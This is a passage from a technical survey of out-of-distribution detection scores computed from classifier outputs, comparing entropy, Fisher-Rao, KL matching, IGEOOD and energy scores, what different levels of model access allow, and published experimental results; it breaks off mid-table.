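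The other measures fit into the same family. The Fisher-Rao distance to u is 2 arccos(Σ√p_k / √C), which decreases as the entropy of order ½ increases. The chi-square divergence is C Σ p_k² − 1, which decreases as the entropy of order 2 increases. As α goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence approaches ln(C p_max), which ranks inputs as MSP does. Total variation equals p_max − 1/C when only one entry is above 1/C, so it also ranks confident outputs by MSP.

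Chi-square leads to the score 1 − Σ p_k², which is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the softmax output will differ. Others derived the same score in different ways. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) used it in *DOCTOR*, a method for detecting misclassified inputs, and Wang and colleagues obtained it from the dynamic cost matrix in WOOD. A second variant of DOCTOR uses only the largest probability and therefore ranks inputs as MSP does.

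The order α determines how much the small entries count. Suppose a ten-class classifier produces two outputs. The concentrated output assigns 0.98 to one class and 0.02 to another. The spread output assigns 0.99 to one class and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine.

| Distance to the uniform distribution | Concentrated output | Spread output | Closer to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
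| Total variation | 0.880 | 0.890 | Concentrated |
| Chi-square | 8.608 | 8.801 | Concentrated |
| KL, output first | 2.205 | 2.225 | Concentrated |
| Fisher-Rao | 2.410 | 2.298 | Spread |

Only Fisher-Rao ranks these two outputs differently from MSP, because the square root enlarges the nine small entries. Entropy can vary more at a given MSP when there are more classes. If the 0.01 is spread over 999 classes instead of nine, the entropy of that output rises from 0.078 to 0.125, above the 0.098 of the concentrated one. At high confidence, MSP nearly determines Σ p_k², however many classes there are. When the MSP is 0.99, Σ p_k² lies between 0.9801 and 0.9802.

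Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with this. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for entropy and MSP on six sets of CIFAR-10 models, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the OOD data. Entropy had the higher AUROC in all twelve comparisons, but only by 0.15 to 0.54 points, while the standard deviation between training runs reached almost 4 points on house numbers. The high correlation that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported between MSP and KL divergence from uniform is also consistent with this. Neither result shows how the scores compare with a thousand classes.

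Reversing the arguments of KL makes the small entries count far more. With the uniform distribution first, the divergence is

KL(u‖p) = −ln C − (1/C) Σ ln p_k

In a ten-class problem, reducing one entry from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ raises this score by 0.92, although the change in probability is negligible. In terms of logits, the score is the energy score at T = 1 minus the average logit and minus ln C. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how some training methods use this direction as a penalty to push the outputs for known OOD images towards uniform.

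Distance from uniform usually indicates confidence, so in an image classifier a small distance suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. Darrin and colleagues use the opposite rule for text generators and flag inputs whose average divergence from uniform is high. The formula alone doesn't determine whether a small or a large distance should be flagged.

### Class templates

A class template can record that a classifier usually gives pictures of cats some probability of being dogs and almost none of being horses. Suppose the cat template is (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) for cat, dog and horse, and two inputs produce the outputs (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.70, 0.02, 0.28). Both outputs contain the same three numbers, but the first assigns 0.28 to dog and the second assigns it to horse.

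| Score | Remainder mostly on dog | Remainder mostly on horse |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Total variation to the template | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fisher-Rao to the template | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| KL(p‖template) | 0.03 | 0.60 |

MSP and entropy cannot separate these inputs at any threshold, while all three distances to the template can. The same is true of very confident outputs. If the template is (0.970, 0.029, 0.001), the Fisher-Rao distance is 0.15 for (0.990, 0.009, 0.001) and 0.31 for (0.990, 0.001, 0.009). Template distances can therefore separate inputs that share an MSP of 0.99, which helps if the classifier distributes the remaining 1% differently for OOD inputs than for normal ones.

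#### The nearest template can hide a mismatch

A detector usually compares the output with every template and keeps the smallest distance, which can reduce the gap. Suppose the classifier often confuses horses with cats, so that the horse template is (0.38, 0.02, 0.60). The score of the output with its remainder mostly on horse then falls from 0.98, its distance from the cat template, to 0.66, its distance from the horse template. With KL, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.21. The other output stays closest to the cat template and keeps its score of 0.24.

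Comparing the output only with the template of the predicted class would preserve the full gap, but it would also flag more normal pictures of horses that the classifier misclassifies as cats. The two rules probably pick the same template for most normal test images. When Gomes and colleagues classified images by the nearest Fisher-Rao template instead of the largest probability, accuracy changed by at most 0.02 points on six combinations of network and dataset. Nearly equal accuracy does not prove that the two rules agree on every image, and it does not show whether they agree on OOD images.

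#### Templates with an even remainder

A template adds information about particular classes only if its remainder is uneven. Suppose every class has a template with a on its own class and b on each of the others. The Bhattacharyya coefficient between p and the template of class k is then

BC = (√a − √b) √p_k + √b Σ √p_j

When a is larger than b, the nearest template is that of the predicted class. The score then combines √p_max and Σ√p_j, which determine MSP and the Fisher-Rao distance to uniform, respectively. It can rank inputs differently from either, but it cannot detect when probability that normally goes to dog has gone to horse instead.

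KL with the output first also combines two simpler scores:

KL(p‖template) = −H(p) − p_max ln(a/b) − ln b

The entropy has a negative sign in the divergence, so among outputs with the same MSP, the one with the higher entropy is closer to the template. Its remaining probability is spread more evenly over the other classes. For ten classes with a = 0.91 and b = 0.01, an output with 0.70 on one class and 0.30 on another has a divergence of 0.84. If the 0.30 is spread evenly over the other nine classes, the divergence is 0.18. An entropy score would instead rank the spread output as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

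#### How far templates lie from the corners

If templates are close to one-hot, the distance to the nearest one is close to a function of MSP. How close they are to one-hot depends on the classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) observed in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that CIFAR-10's classes are relatively distinct, whereas many of ImageNet's look alike, so a classifier often spreads probability among several of them. They also found that the shape of the output often depends on the class. This led them to propose KL matching, which averages the softmax outputs for each predicted class into a template and scores an input by the smallest KL divergence between its softmax output and any template.

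When a template is such an average, its largest entry is normally the average MSP for that predicted class, which can be used to calculate how far the template lies from its corner. An average MSP of 0.99 gives a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.20. An average of 0.80 gives a distance of 0.93, about 30% of the maximum, and leaves much more probability to form patterns among the other classes.

A high temperature can move templates away from the corners even when the classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose the top logit exceeds each of nine others by 10. The top probability is then 0.9996 at T = 1 but 0.42 at T = 5.3. Gomes and colleagues selected T = 5.3 for both of their CIFAR-10 networks when using outputs alone, and temperatures between 1 and 2.1 for the other four combinations of network and dataset. An analysis with one-hot references therefore describes their CIFAR-10 scores poorly, though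 it may be more accurate for the others.

### Stored outputs

One template per class fails when a class has several typical patterns. Suppose half of the cat pictures produce (0.80, 0.20, 0.00) and the other half produce (0.80, 0.00, 0.20). The template is their average, (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). Every cat picture is at a Fisher-Rao distance of 0.69 from this template, while an output equal to the average, which no cat picture produced, has a distance of zero.

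A stored-sample reference avoids the averaging. The detector keeps the outputs of many in-distribution inputs and measures the distance from a new output to the nearest stored one. In this example, normal pictures score zero and the output (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) scores 0.69. Darrin and colleagues use this type of reference for text, with one stored distribution per text.

Storing all the training outputs has drawbacks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each input requires 50,000 comparisons instead of ten. The nearest-neighbour rule is also sensitive to single examples, because storing the output of one strange image makes every similar output look normal. If nearly all the stored outputs lie close to the corners, the score is again close to MSP.

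### Taking the smallest distance or the sum

IGEOOD sums the distances to all the class templates, which Gomes and colleagues found slightly better than keeping the smallest. Replacing the templates with one-hot distributions shows what the sum measures:

S(p) = Σ 2 arccos √p_k

With ten classes, an output that puts all its probability on one class is at distance 0 from that class's corner and π from the other nine, so its sum is 9π ≈ 28.3. The uniform output is about 2.5 from every corner, so its sum is about 25.0. So a low sum signals an OOD input, whereas a small minimum distance signals a normal one. Gomes and colleagues' decision rule matches this, since it flags an input when the sum is at or below the threshold.

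| Output over ten classes | MSP | Smallest distance | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one class | 1.00 | 0.00 | 28.27 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 on two classes | 0.70 | 1.16 | 28.27 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 on two classes | 0.50 | 1.57 | 28.27 |
| 0.99 on one class, rest spread over nine | 0.99 | 0.20 | 27.87 |
| Even over three classes | 0.33 | 1.91 | 27.72 |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 2.50 | 24.98 |

The sum doesn't depend on how probability is split between two classes if the other classes have none. If the two probabilities are x and 1 − x, then √x and √(1 − x) are the cosine and sine of the same angle, so the two distances always add up to π. With only two classes, the sum is therefore π for every output, and the detector can't rank inputs. With more classes, any probability on a third class lowers the sum. The drop is steep near zero, where raising an entry from 0 to 0.001 reduces its term by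 0.063. This is why the detector scores the output with an MSP of 0.99 as more suspicious than an even split between two classes.

That blind spot could help with ordinary photographs of several objects, on which Li, Lu and colleagues found that standard scores do badly. The sum will not penalise these photographs if their uncertainty is mostly between two classes, and it will still detect OOD inputs if they leave small amounts of probability on many classes. Gomes and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the sum uses extra information from the other logits. But an OOD image that resembles two known classes equally would score as well as a perfectly certain prediction.

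The blind spot is specific to Fisher-Rao. The same sum over one-hot references behaves differently with other measures:

- For total variation, Σ(1 − p_k) is C − 1 for every output, so the sum contains no information.
- For squared Hellinger distance, the sum is C − Σ√p_k, which ranks inputs exactly as the Fisher-Rao distance to uniform does.
- For KL with the reference first, the sum is −Σ ln p_k, which ranks inputs exactly as KL(u‖p) does.

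Softer templates change the Fisher-Rao result too. With ten templates that each put 0.91 on their own class and 0.01 on each of the others, the sum is 27.1 for an output with all its probability on one class and 25.8 for an even split between two classes, so the two sums are no longer equal. But an output that exactly matches a template has a sum of only 23.3, which makes it look more suspicious than the even split. Its smallest distance to a template is zero. The sum therefore doesn't measure how typical an output is, even though it adds up distances to typical outputs.

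### Permutation invariance

A score is permutation-invariant if it does not depend on which class has which probability. Ten different probabilities can be assigned to ten classes in 3,628,800 ways, and a permutation-invariant score gives the same value to all of them.

For distances that treat all classes alike, the references determine whether relabelling the classes can change the score. Relabelling leaves the uniform distribution unchanged and only reorders the one-hot distributions, so the smallest distance to the references and the sum of the distances both stay the same. Relabelling the cat template (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) can produce a distribution that is not among the templates, and the score can then change.

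| Score | Permutation-invariant |
|---|---|
| MSP, entropies and Σ p_k² | Yes |
| Fisher-Rao, KL or total variation to one-hot or uniform references | Yes |
| The same distances to templates with an even remainder, equal for all classes | Yes |
| Distance to class templates estimated from data, smallest or summed | Generally no |
| Distance to the nearest stored output | Generally no |
| Wasserstein distance with unequal costs | Generally no |

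Many scores fall into the invariant group. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tests Shannon, generalised, Rényi, guessing and collision entropies, none of which depends on the class labels. Invariant scores can differ from one another, as the concentrated and spread outputs showed, but none can distinguish the two outputs in the template example.

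Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, treat this invariance as a defect, because the meaning of a label can matter. Their alternative, Rel-U, needs no reference distribution. It assigns a weight D_ij to every pair of classes and computes

s(p) = Σ D_ij p_i p_j

If every pair of different classes has weight 1, this equals 1 − Σ p_k², the DOCTOR score. Rel-U instead learns the weights from examples. A pair gets a large weight if its two classes share probability more in wrong predictions than in correct ones. In the template example, both outputs have a DOCTOR score of 0.43. Suppose the weight for cat and dog is 0.2 and the other weights stay at 1. The score is then 0.12 for the output that leans towards dog and 0.41 for the one that leans towards horse.

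Dadalto and colleagues tested Rel-U on misclassification detection, where it had the lowest false positive rate in 11 of 20 experiments. They note that the approach extends to any task with both positive and negative examples. For OOD detection, it would require collecting OOD examples in advance, whereas class templates need only in-distribution data. The learned weights also might not suit OOD inputs from a different source.

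Wan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that class identity matters. They study classifiers trained with auxiliary OOD images, for which the usual target is the uniform distribution. In their example, where the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a uniform target for an OOD image of a school bus discards the fact that a bus resembles a truck more than a cat. Replacing the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction lowered FPR95 in all six comparisons they summarise, by 0.64% to 9.11%.

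This result concerns training targets rather than scores, so it does not show that templates detect OOD inputs better. The same resemblance could make a template detector worse. If an image of a school bus produces the softmax output typical of a truck, including the usual distribution of the remaining probability over the other classes, that output will be close to the truck template. A template detector can catch the bus only if its differences from a truck change the softmax output.

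## Mathematical analysis: what each level of access to the model allows

All the distances so far need the complete softmax output. A user may see less, such as only the predicted label, or more, such as the logits. The table lists the levels of access from least to most revealing, and each level also allows the scores in the rows above it. The bounds and examples below come from the definitions unless a source is named.

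| What the user can read | What the user can compute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | One fixed score per class | All the probabilities |
| Largest few probabilities | MSP, and bounds on many distances | How the remainder is divided |
| All probabilities | Every distance between class distributions, at any temperature | The overall level of the logits |
| Logits | Energy score and maximum logit | How the output responds to a change in the input |
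| Gradients with respect to the input | The same scores after a small, chosen change to the input | The hidden features |
| Hidden activations | Distances between features | – |

### A label alone

A detector that receives only predicted labels can produce at most C different scores, one per class, so it cannot rank two inputs with the same label. It could flag every input labelled "horse", but that helps only if OOD inputs get this label unusually often.

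Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a user can partly overcome this limit by repeating a question and counting the answers. This works poorly when the model is confident. In 100 repetitions, the chance of seeing only the top answer is 37% if its probability is 0.99 and 90% if it is 0.999, so 100 repetitions are often too few to distinguish the two probabilities.

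### The largest few probabilities

Some services return only the largest probabilities. This is enough for MSP, but a distance also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The user can still calculate upper and lower bounds on the Fisher-Rao distance.

Let r be the total probability the model gives to the classes that the service does not report, Q the total reference probability of those classes, and q_min the smallest reference probability among them. The user can compute B, the sum of √(p_k q_k) over the reported classes. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is B plus the same sum over the unreported classes.

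By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the unknown sum is at most √(rQ). It reaches this value when p divides r among the unreported classes in the same proportions as the reference. The sum is a concave function of the unknown probabilities, so it is smallest when all of r falls on one class, the one with reference probability q_min. It is therefore at least √(r q_min). A larger coefficient means a smaller distance, so

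2 arccos(B + √(rQ)) ≤ d(p, q) ≤ 2 arccos(B + √(r q_min))

An unreported probability also cannot exceed the smallest reported one, which sometimes narrows the range.

Suppose a ten-class service reports only three probabilities, 0.90, 0.06 and 0.02, and the cat template has the same values for those classes. In both distributions, the other seven classes share the remaining 0.02, and the template's smallest probability among them is 0.0001. The Fisher-Rao distance can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.39, while total variation can be at most 0.02. The next table gives the largest possible distances when the reported entries match the template and the template has a zero among the unreported classes.

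| Unreported probability | Largest total variation | Largest Fisher-Rao distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.089 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.028 |

Making the Fisher-Rao range ten times narrower requires reducing the unreported probability about a hundredfold. KL divergence has no upper limit when the reference comes first, because an unreported probability could be arbitrarily close to zero. When the output comes first, the range in the cat example is 0 to 0.11.

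Having only the top probability limits temperature scaling even more. If a thousand-class model reports only a top probability of 0.99, its MSP at T = 5 could be anywhere from about 0.01, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 999 classes, to about 0.71, if it is all on one class.

A score that uses only the largest entries avoids the problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include one such score, GEN, which sums p^γ (1 − p)^γ over the M largest probabilities, with γ between 0 and 1. A high sum suggests an OOD input. But the choice of M can reverse the ranking of two inputs. For example, two outputs over 1,000 classes might both have a top probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 on a single class in the first and spread evenly over the other 999 in the second. At γ = 0.1, their sums are 1.26 and 0.95 when M = 2, but 1.26 and 6.64 when M = 20.

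### All the probabilities

A user who sees all the probabilities can apply any temperature without seeing the logits. Let S be the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes. Then exp(z_i) = S p_i, and

exp(z_i / T) = S^(1/T) · p_i^(1/T)

The factor S^(1/T) is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax:

softmax(z/T)_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

In the earlier example, the logits 5, 2 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Raising these to the power 1/5 gives 0.987, 0.543 and 0.443. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.500, 0.275 and 0.224, which match the probabilities computed from the logits at T = 5, up to rounding. If the service has already applied an unknown temperature, the user can only multiply that temperature by a chosen factor.

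#### Rounding to two decimals

The calculation needs accurate small probabilities, and two decimals are far too few for a confident classifier. For example, a template of (0.970, 0.029, 0.001) for cat, dog and horse would round to (0.97, 0.03, 0.00), which reduces the probability of horse to zero.

| Score | Output (0.9962, 0.0031, 0.0007) | Output (0.9954, 0.0006, 0.0040) | Either output after rounding |
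|---|---|---|---|
| MSP at T = 1 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| MSP at T = 5 | 0.645 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Fisher-Rao to the template | 0.231 | 0.300 | 0.348 |

When rounded to two decimals, both outputs become (1.00, 0.00, 0.00), so every score is the same for both. Changing the temperature cannot undo this, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The rounded output is also farther from the template than either original output.

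With many classes, rounding can remove much more probability. If a thousand-class output has 0.60 on one class and 0.40 spread evenly over the rest, every entry but the largest rounds to zero. The rounded entries add up to only 0.60, so the loss is detectable. Rounding log-probabilities causes much smaller relative errors, since an error of 0.00005 in a logarithm changes the probability by only 0.005% of its value.

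### What the logits add

The ratio of two probabilities determines the difference between their logits, since z_i − z_j = ln(p_i / p_j). The softmax therefore discards exactly one number, the constant that one could add to every logit. The energy score and the maximum logit both depend on it:

| Logits | Softmax output | Maximum logit | Energy score at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | 5 | 5.07 |
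| (15, 12, 11) | (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | 15 | 15.07 |

No function of the probabilities alone can give both energy scores. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive the exact relation at T = 1:

energy score = maximum logit − ln MSP

For a confident prediction, ln MSP is close to zero, so the energy score nearly equals the maximum logit. In an example from Liu and colleagues using a CIFAR-10 classifier, an ordinary image and a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

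Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of in-distribution data, because each step raises the correct logit and lowers the others. But these steps on the logits sum to zero, and adding the same amount to every logit for an input does not change the training loss. The loss therefore does not directly determine the constant that softmax discards. Any link between that constant and how familiar the input is must come from how the network's features and weights happen to develop.

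The benefit of using logits instead of softmax outputs varies in practice. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replacing MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between the maximum logit and MSP on CIFAR-10. On Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 85.8%, compared with 76.0% for MSP. They attribute such gains to similar classes sharing probability, which lowers the MSP but not the maximum logit. For example, the logits (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 0) have the same maximum, but their MSPs are about 0.5 and 1.

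The loss of the constant is specific to the softmax. Classifiers that can assign several labels to one image usually apply a sigmoid to each logit separately, s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A user can invert this with z = ln(s / (1 − s)), so for these models accurate probabilities give the user the same information as the logits.

### Gradients and hidden activations

The gradient of a score with respect to the input shows which small changes to the pixels raise or lower the score. Detectors use the gradient to alter the input slightly and then score the new output. Two inputs with the same output can have different gradients, so their scores may differ after the alteration. A user who has no access to gradients but sees accurate probabilities can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so this takes 3,072 extra queries.

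Hidden activations can contain information that the logits lack. The ResNet-34 that Gomes and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 512 features in its last block and ten logits. Because a linear layer maps the features to the logits, the features can change along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. This loss can disappear when there are more classes than features. The ViT-B/16 that Shin and Kim studied has 768 features in its last hidden layer and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its logits can in principle preserve all the information in that layer, though not everything in earlier ones.

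### Two meanings of black-box, and what services return

Gomes and colleagues define black-box access as seeing the logits. In their grey-box setting, the user has all the network's parameters but must compute the score from the softmax output. This restriction is mainly for fair comparison, since anyone with all the parameters can usually read the hidden layers too. Darrin and colleagues define black-box access as seeing the probabilities but no internal states.

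The difference affects which methods can be compared fairly. IGEOOD's output score needs only a temperature-scaled softmax, so it also works under Darrin and colleagues' stricter definition. The energy score does not, although they include it among their softmax-based baselines.

Darrin and colleagues chose their definition partly because companies offer text generators through APIs, which let other programs send requests to a model. Current APIs often return less than either definition assumes:

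| Service | What it returns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning effort set to "none" | Up to 20 log-probabilities per token |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No log-probabilities |
| Anthropic: Claude through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No log-probabilities |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | Up to 20 log-probabilities per token |

A token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives the 20-token limit and warns that the service sometimes returns fewer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that both log-probability settings are ignored. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes the Google feature. In *Missing logprobs support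 in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities.

None of these interfaces provides logits or the distribution over the whole vocabulary, so none fully matches either definition. Twenty values can be enough when a prompt asks for one of a few labels. Dong asks Gemini to classify a sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and shows log-probabilities of −0.0214 for neutral, −4.8219 for positive and −5.6293 for negative. The corresponding probabilities are 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which add up to about 0.99. Dividing each by their sum gives a three-class distribution that any of the distances can use, provided each label starts with a different token. This discards the roughly 0.01 of probability that went to other tokens, which might be a useful warning sign.

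### The data each method needs

Detectors need data as well as access to the model. MSP, entropy and the energy score at T = 1 need no reference data, only unlabelled in-distribution inputs to set their thresholds. The same is true of RAINPROOF with a uniform reference. Its other version also needs a stored set of in-distribution texts, but not the correct answers for them. Darrin and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 80% of in-distribution data pass, a looser standard than the usual 95%.

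IGEOOD needs labelled data. For each class, Gomes and colleagues take the training images with that label and search for the centroid with the smallest average Fisher-Rao distance to the model's outputs for those images. KL matching groups outputs by predicted class, so it can use unlabelled images.

Some methods also need data for tuning. IGEOOD can run without OOD examples, but Gomes and colleagues chose its settings, including the temperature, on a separate OOD dataset, iSUN, for the black-box and grey-box experiments. They tuned the competing methods the same way. A user with no OOD data would have to choose the temperature another way.

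### Inputs with the same output

If two inputs produce the same output, every score computed from that output is the same for both, whatever distance formula or reference it uses. A score based on logits can separate two inputs with identical probabilities, but not two inputs with identical logits.

The limit also applies when the outputs of in-distribution and OOD inputs only partly overlap. Let V be the total variation between the output distributions of in-distribution and OOD inputs. Whatever set of outputs a detector accepts, the shares of in-distribution and OOD inputs it accepts differ by at most V. If V is 0.60 and the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, it must accept at least 35% of OOD inputs, so its TNR is at most 65%. A better distance between softmax outputs can bring the TNR closer to this bound but not above it.

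### Extreme confidence far from the training data

A model's outputs are especially misleading for the scaled-up inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. The theorem covers networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, including those with max or average pooling. It does not cover Vision Transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise affine.

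The proof relies on the scaled input αx eventually staying in one of the network's affine regions. It must do so because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, so αx cannot return to a region it has left. In the final region, the logit of class k is α v_k·x + a_k, where v_k is a vector of weights and a_k is a constant. If class m has the largest slope v_k·x, its probability is

p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[α (v_k − v_m)·x + a_k − a_m])

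with the sum over all classes other than m. Every factor multiplying α is negative, so the sum shrinks to zero and p_m approaches 1.

This requires a single largest slope. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no two classes have the same weight vector within a region, which they consider a very mild condition. Even then, two slopes can tie for particular inputs, so the theorem holds only for almost every x.

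Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on uniform random noise. They found the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence, then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range and counted how many the network still classified with confidence above 95%. They compared standard training with ACET, a method that trains the network to be uncertain on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them.

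| Training data | Median α, standard | Above 95% in valid range, standard | Median α, ACET | Above 95% in valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but the same construction also produced confident errors on valid images. ACET greatly reduced these errors, but it could not remove the high confidence at large α. It also requires retraining, which a user with access only to the model's outputs cannot do.

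#### What temperature and distance can repair

A fixed temperature above 1 only shifts the effect to larger logit gaps. With two classes and T = 5, a logit gap of 2 gives a top probability of 0.60, a gap of 20 gives 0.98, and a gap of 200 gives a value within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1.

Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques operating on the output cannot identify these inputs. This holds for any score in which higher confidence counts as more normal, including MSP, entropy and the distance to the nearest one-hot prediction. A distance to class templates can behave differently because it can also detect outputs that are more confident than is typical. Suppose each of ten templates comes from a logit gap of 10 at T = 5.3, so that its largest entry is 0.42. A completely certain prediction is then 1.73 from the nearest template, more than half the maximum distance. The detector can flag it, but would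 also flag any normal image with an equally extreme output.

IGEOOD loses this advantage because it flags inputs whose sums of distances are low. With the same ten templates, the sum is 10.2 for an output that matches a template and 25.4 for a fully certain prediction.

Access to the logits gives another way to catch some of these inputs. If the largest slope is positive, the energy score grows without limit as α increases. The usual rule flags only low energy scores, so it would accept such an input, but a second threshold could reject scores higher than any seen on in-distribution data. If every slope is negative, the energy score falls without limit and the usual rule eventually flags the input, even though the input's MSP approaches 1.

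## Experiments using the outputs alone

Experiments with three detectors show how well a user could do in practice with only a classifier's outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues first posted KL matching in 2019, Gomes and colleagues published IGEOOD in 2022, and Liu, Lochman and Zach proposed a generalised entropy in *GEN* (2023). Each group tested its detector on image classifiers that were then common, so the results describe the state of the art in those years.

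| | KL matching | IGEOOD | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Average output for each predicted class | Fitted centroid for each true class | None stored |
| Measure | KL, output first | Fisher-Rao | Generalised entropy |
| How it combines the distances | Keeps the smallest | Adds them up | – |
| Data it needs besides the threshold | Unlabelled held-out images | Labelled training images, and OOD images to choose the temperature | None |

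### KL matching

KL matching has four steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on held-out in-distribution images.
2. Group the outputs by predicted class and average each group. The average for class k is its template, d_k.
3. For a new input with softmax output p, compute KL(p‖d_k) for every class.
4. Keep the smallest value, and flag the input if that value is above the threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet-1K and the other on Places365, without tuning anything on OOD data. The table gives AUROCs in percent. In Rademacher noise, every pixel value is randomly −1 or 1. The blobs are computer-generated shapes, and Places69 contains scene categories not in Places365.

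| Training data | OOD data | MSP | Maximum logit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| ImageNet-1K | Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| ImageNet-1K | Blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| ImageNet-1K | LSUN (scenes) | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| ImageNet-1K | Places365 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93 | 96 | 93 |
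| Places365 | Rademacher noise | 89 | 93 | 100 |
| Places365 | Blobs | 72 | 98 | 93 |
| Places365 | Textures | 65 | 79 | 79 |
| Places365 | Places69 | 61 | 64 | 65 |

On ImageNet, the reported means are 85.2% for MSP (though its six figures average 83.8%), 87.2% for the maximum logit and 88.7% for KL matching. KL matching has a higher mean than the maximum logit because of its result on the blobs. On the three sets of photographs, the maximum logit averages 82.3%, KL matching 81.0% and MSP 78.0%. On the Places365 network, KL matching and the maximum logit both average 85.8%, far above MSP.

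Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the maximum logit and KL matching perform similarly, and recommended the maximum logit, which needs no templates. A user who sees only probabilities cannot compute the maximum logit but can use KL matching, which achieved most of the same improvement over MSP.

KL matching also did better on the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. On the ImageNet network's three sets of photographs, KL matching scored 38% to 48%, compared with 22% to 36% for the maximum logit and 21% to 27% for MSP. The inputs that KL matching ranked as most suspicious therefore contained fewer false alarms, even though its overall ranking was no better than the maximum logit's.

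#### The cost of many classes

Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that KL matching compares every output with every template, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of classes. They consider this acceptable at 1,000 classes but prohibitive at tens of thousands.

The computation is simpler than it looks, because

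KL(p‖d_k) = Σ p_j ln p_j − Σ p_j ln d_kj

and the first sum is the same for every template. With the logarithms of the templates stored in advance, the comparison takes about C² multiplications. That is one million for 1,000 classes and 400 million for 20,000, whereas a ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion to process one image. The templates for 20,000 classes take up 1.6 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. At 50,000 classes the figures rise to 2.5 billion multiplications and 10 gigabytes, and the objection becomes serious.

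#### Templates from training or held-out images

The choice of images for the templates affects the results. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, compared their own version of KL matching with the published OpenOOD results for the same ResNet-50. Their version had an AUROC of 75.2% on near-OOD data and 86.3% on far-OOD data, 1.5 and 1.3 points lower than the published results. They attribute the difference to estimating the templates on training images, whereas OpenOOD used validation images.

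The near-OOD result supports this explanation well, because their figures for MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score matched OpenOOD's to within 0.02 points. On far-OOD data, their figures for those three scores were also about 0.7 points lower than OpenOOD's, so roughly half of the loss there probably has another cause. A loss of 1.5 points is enough to change whether KL matching beats MSP on near-OOD data, because MSP's 76.0% lies between the results for KL matching with training templates and with validation templates.

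A likely reason is that a network is more confident on images it was trained on, which moves the templates towards the corners of the simplex. Suppose training images give the cat template (0.990, 0.008, 0.002) and held-out images give (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Suppose also that an ordinary new cat picture produces the output (0.85, 0.12, 0.03) and an OOD image produces (0.990, 0.008, 0.002).

| Template | KL for the ordinary picture | KL for the OOD image |
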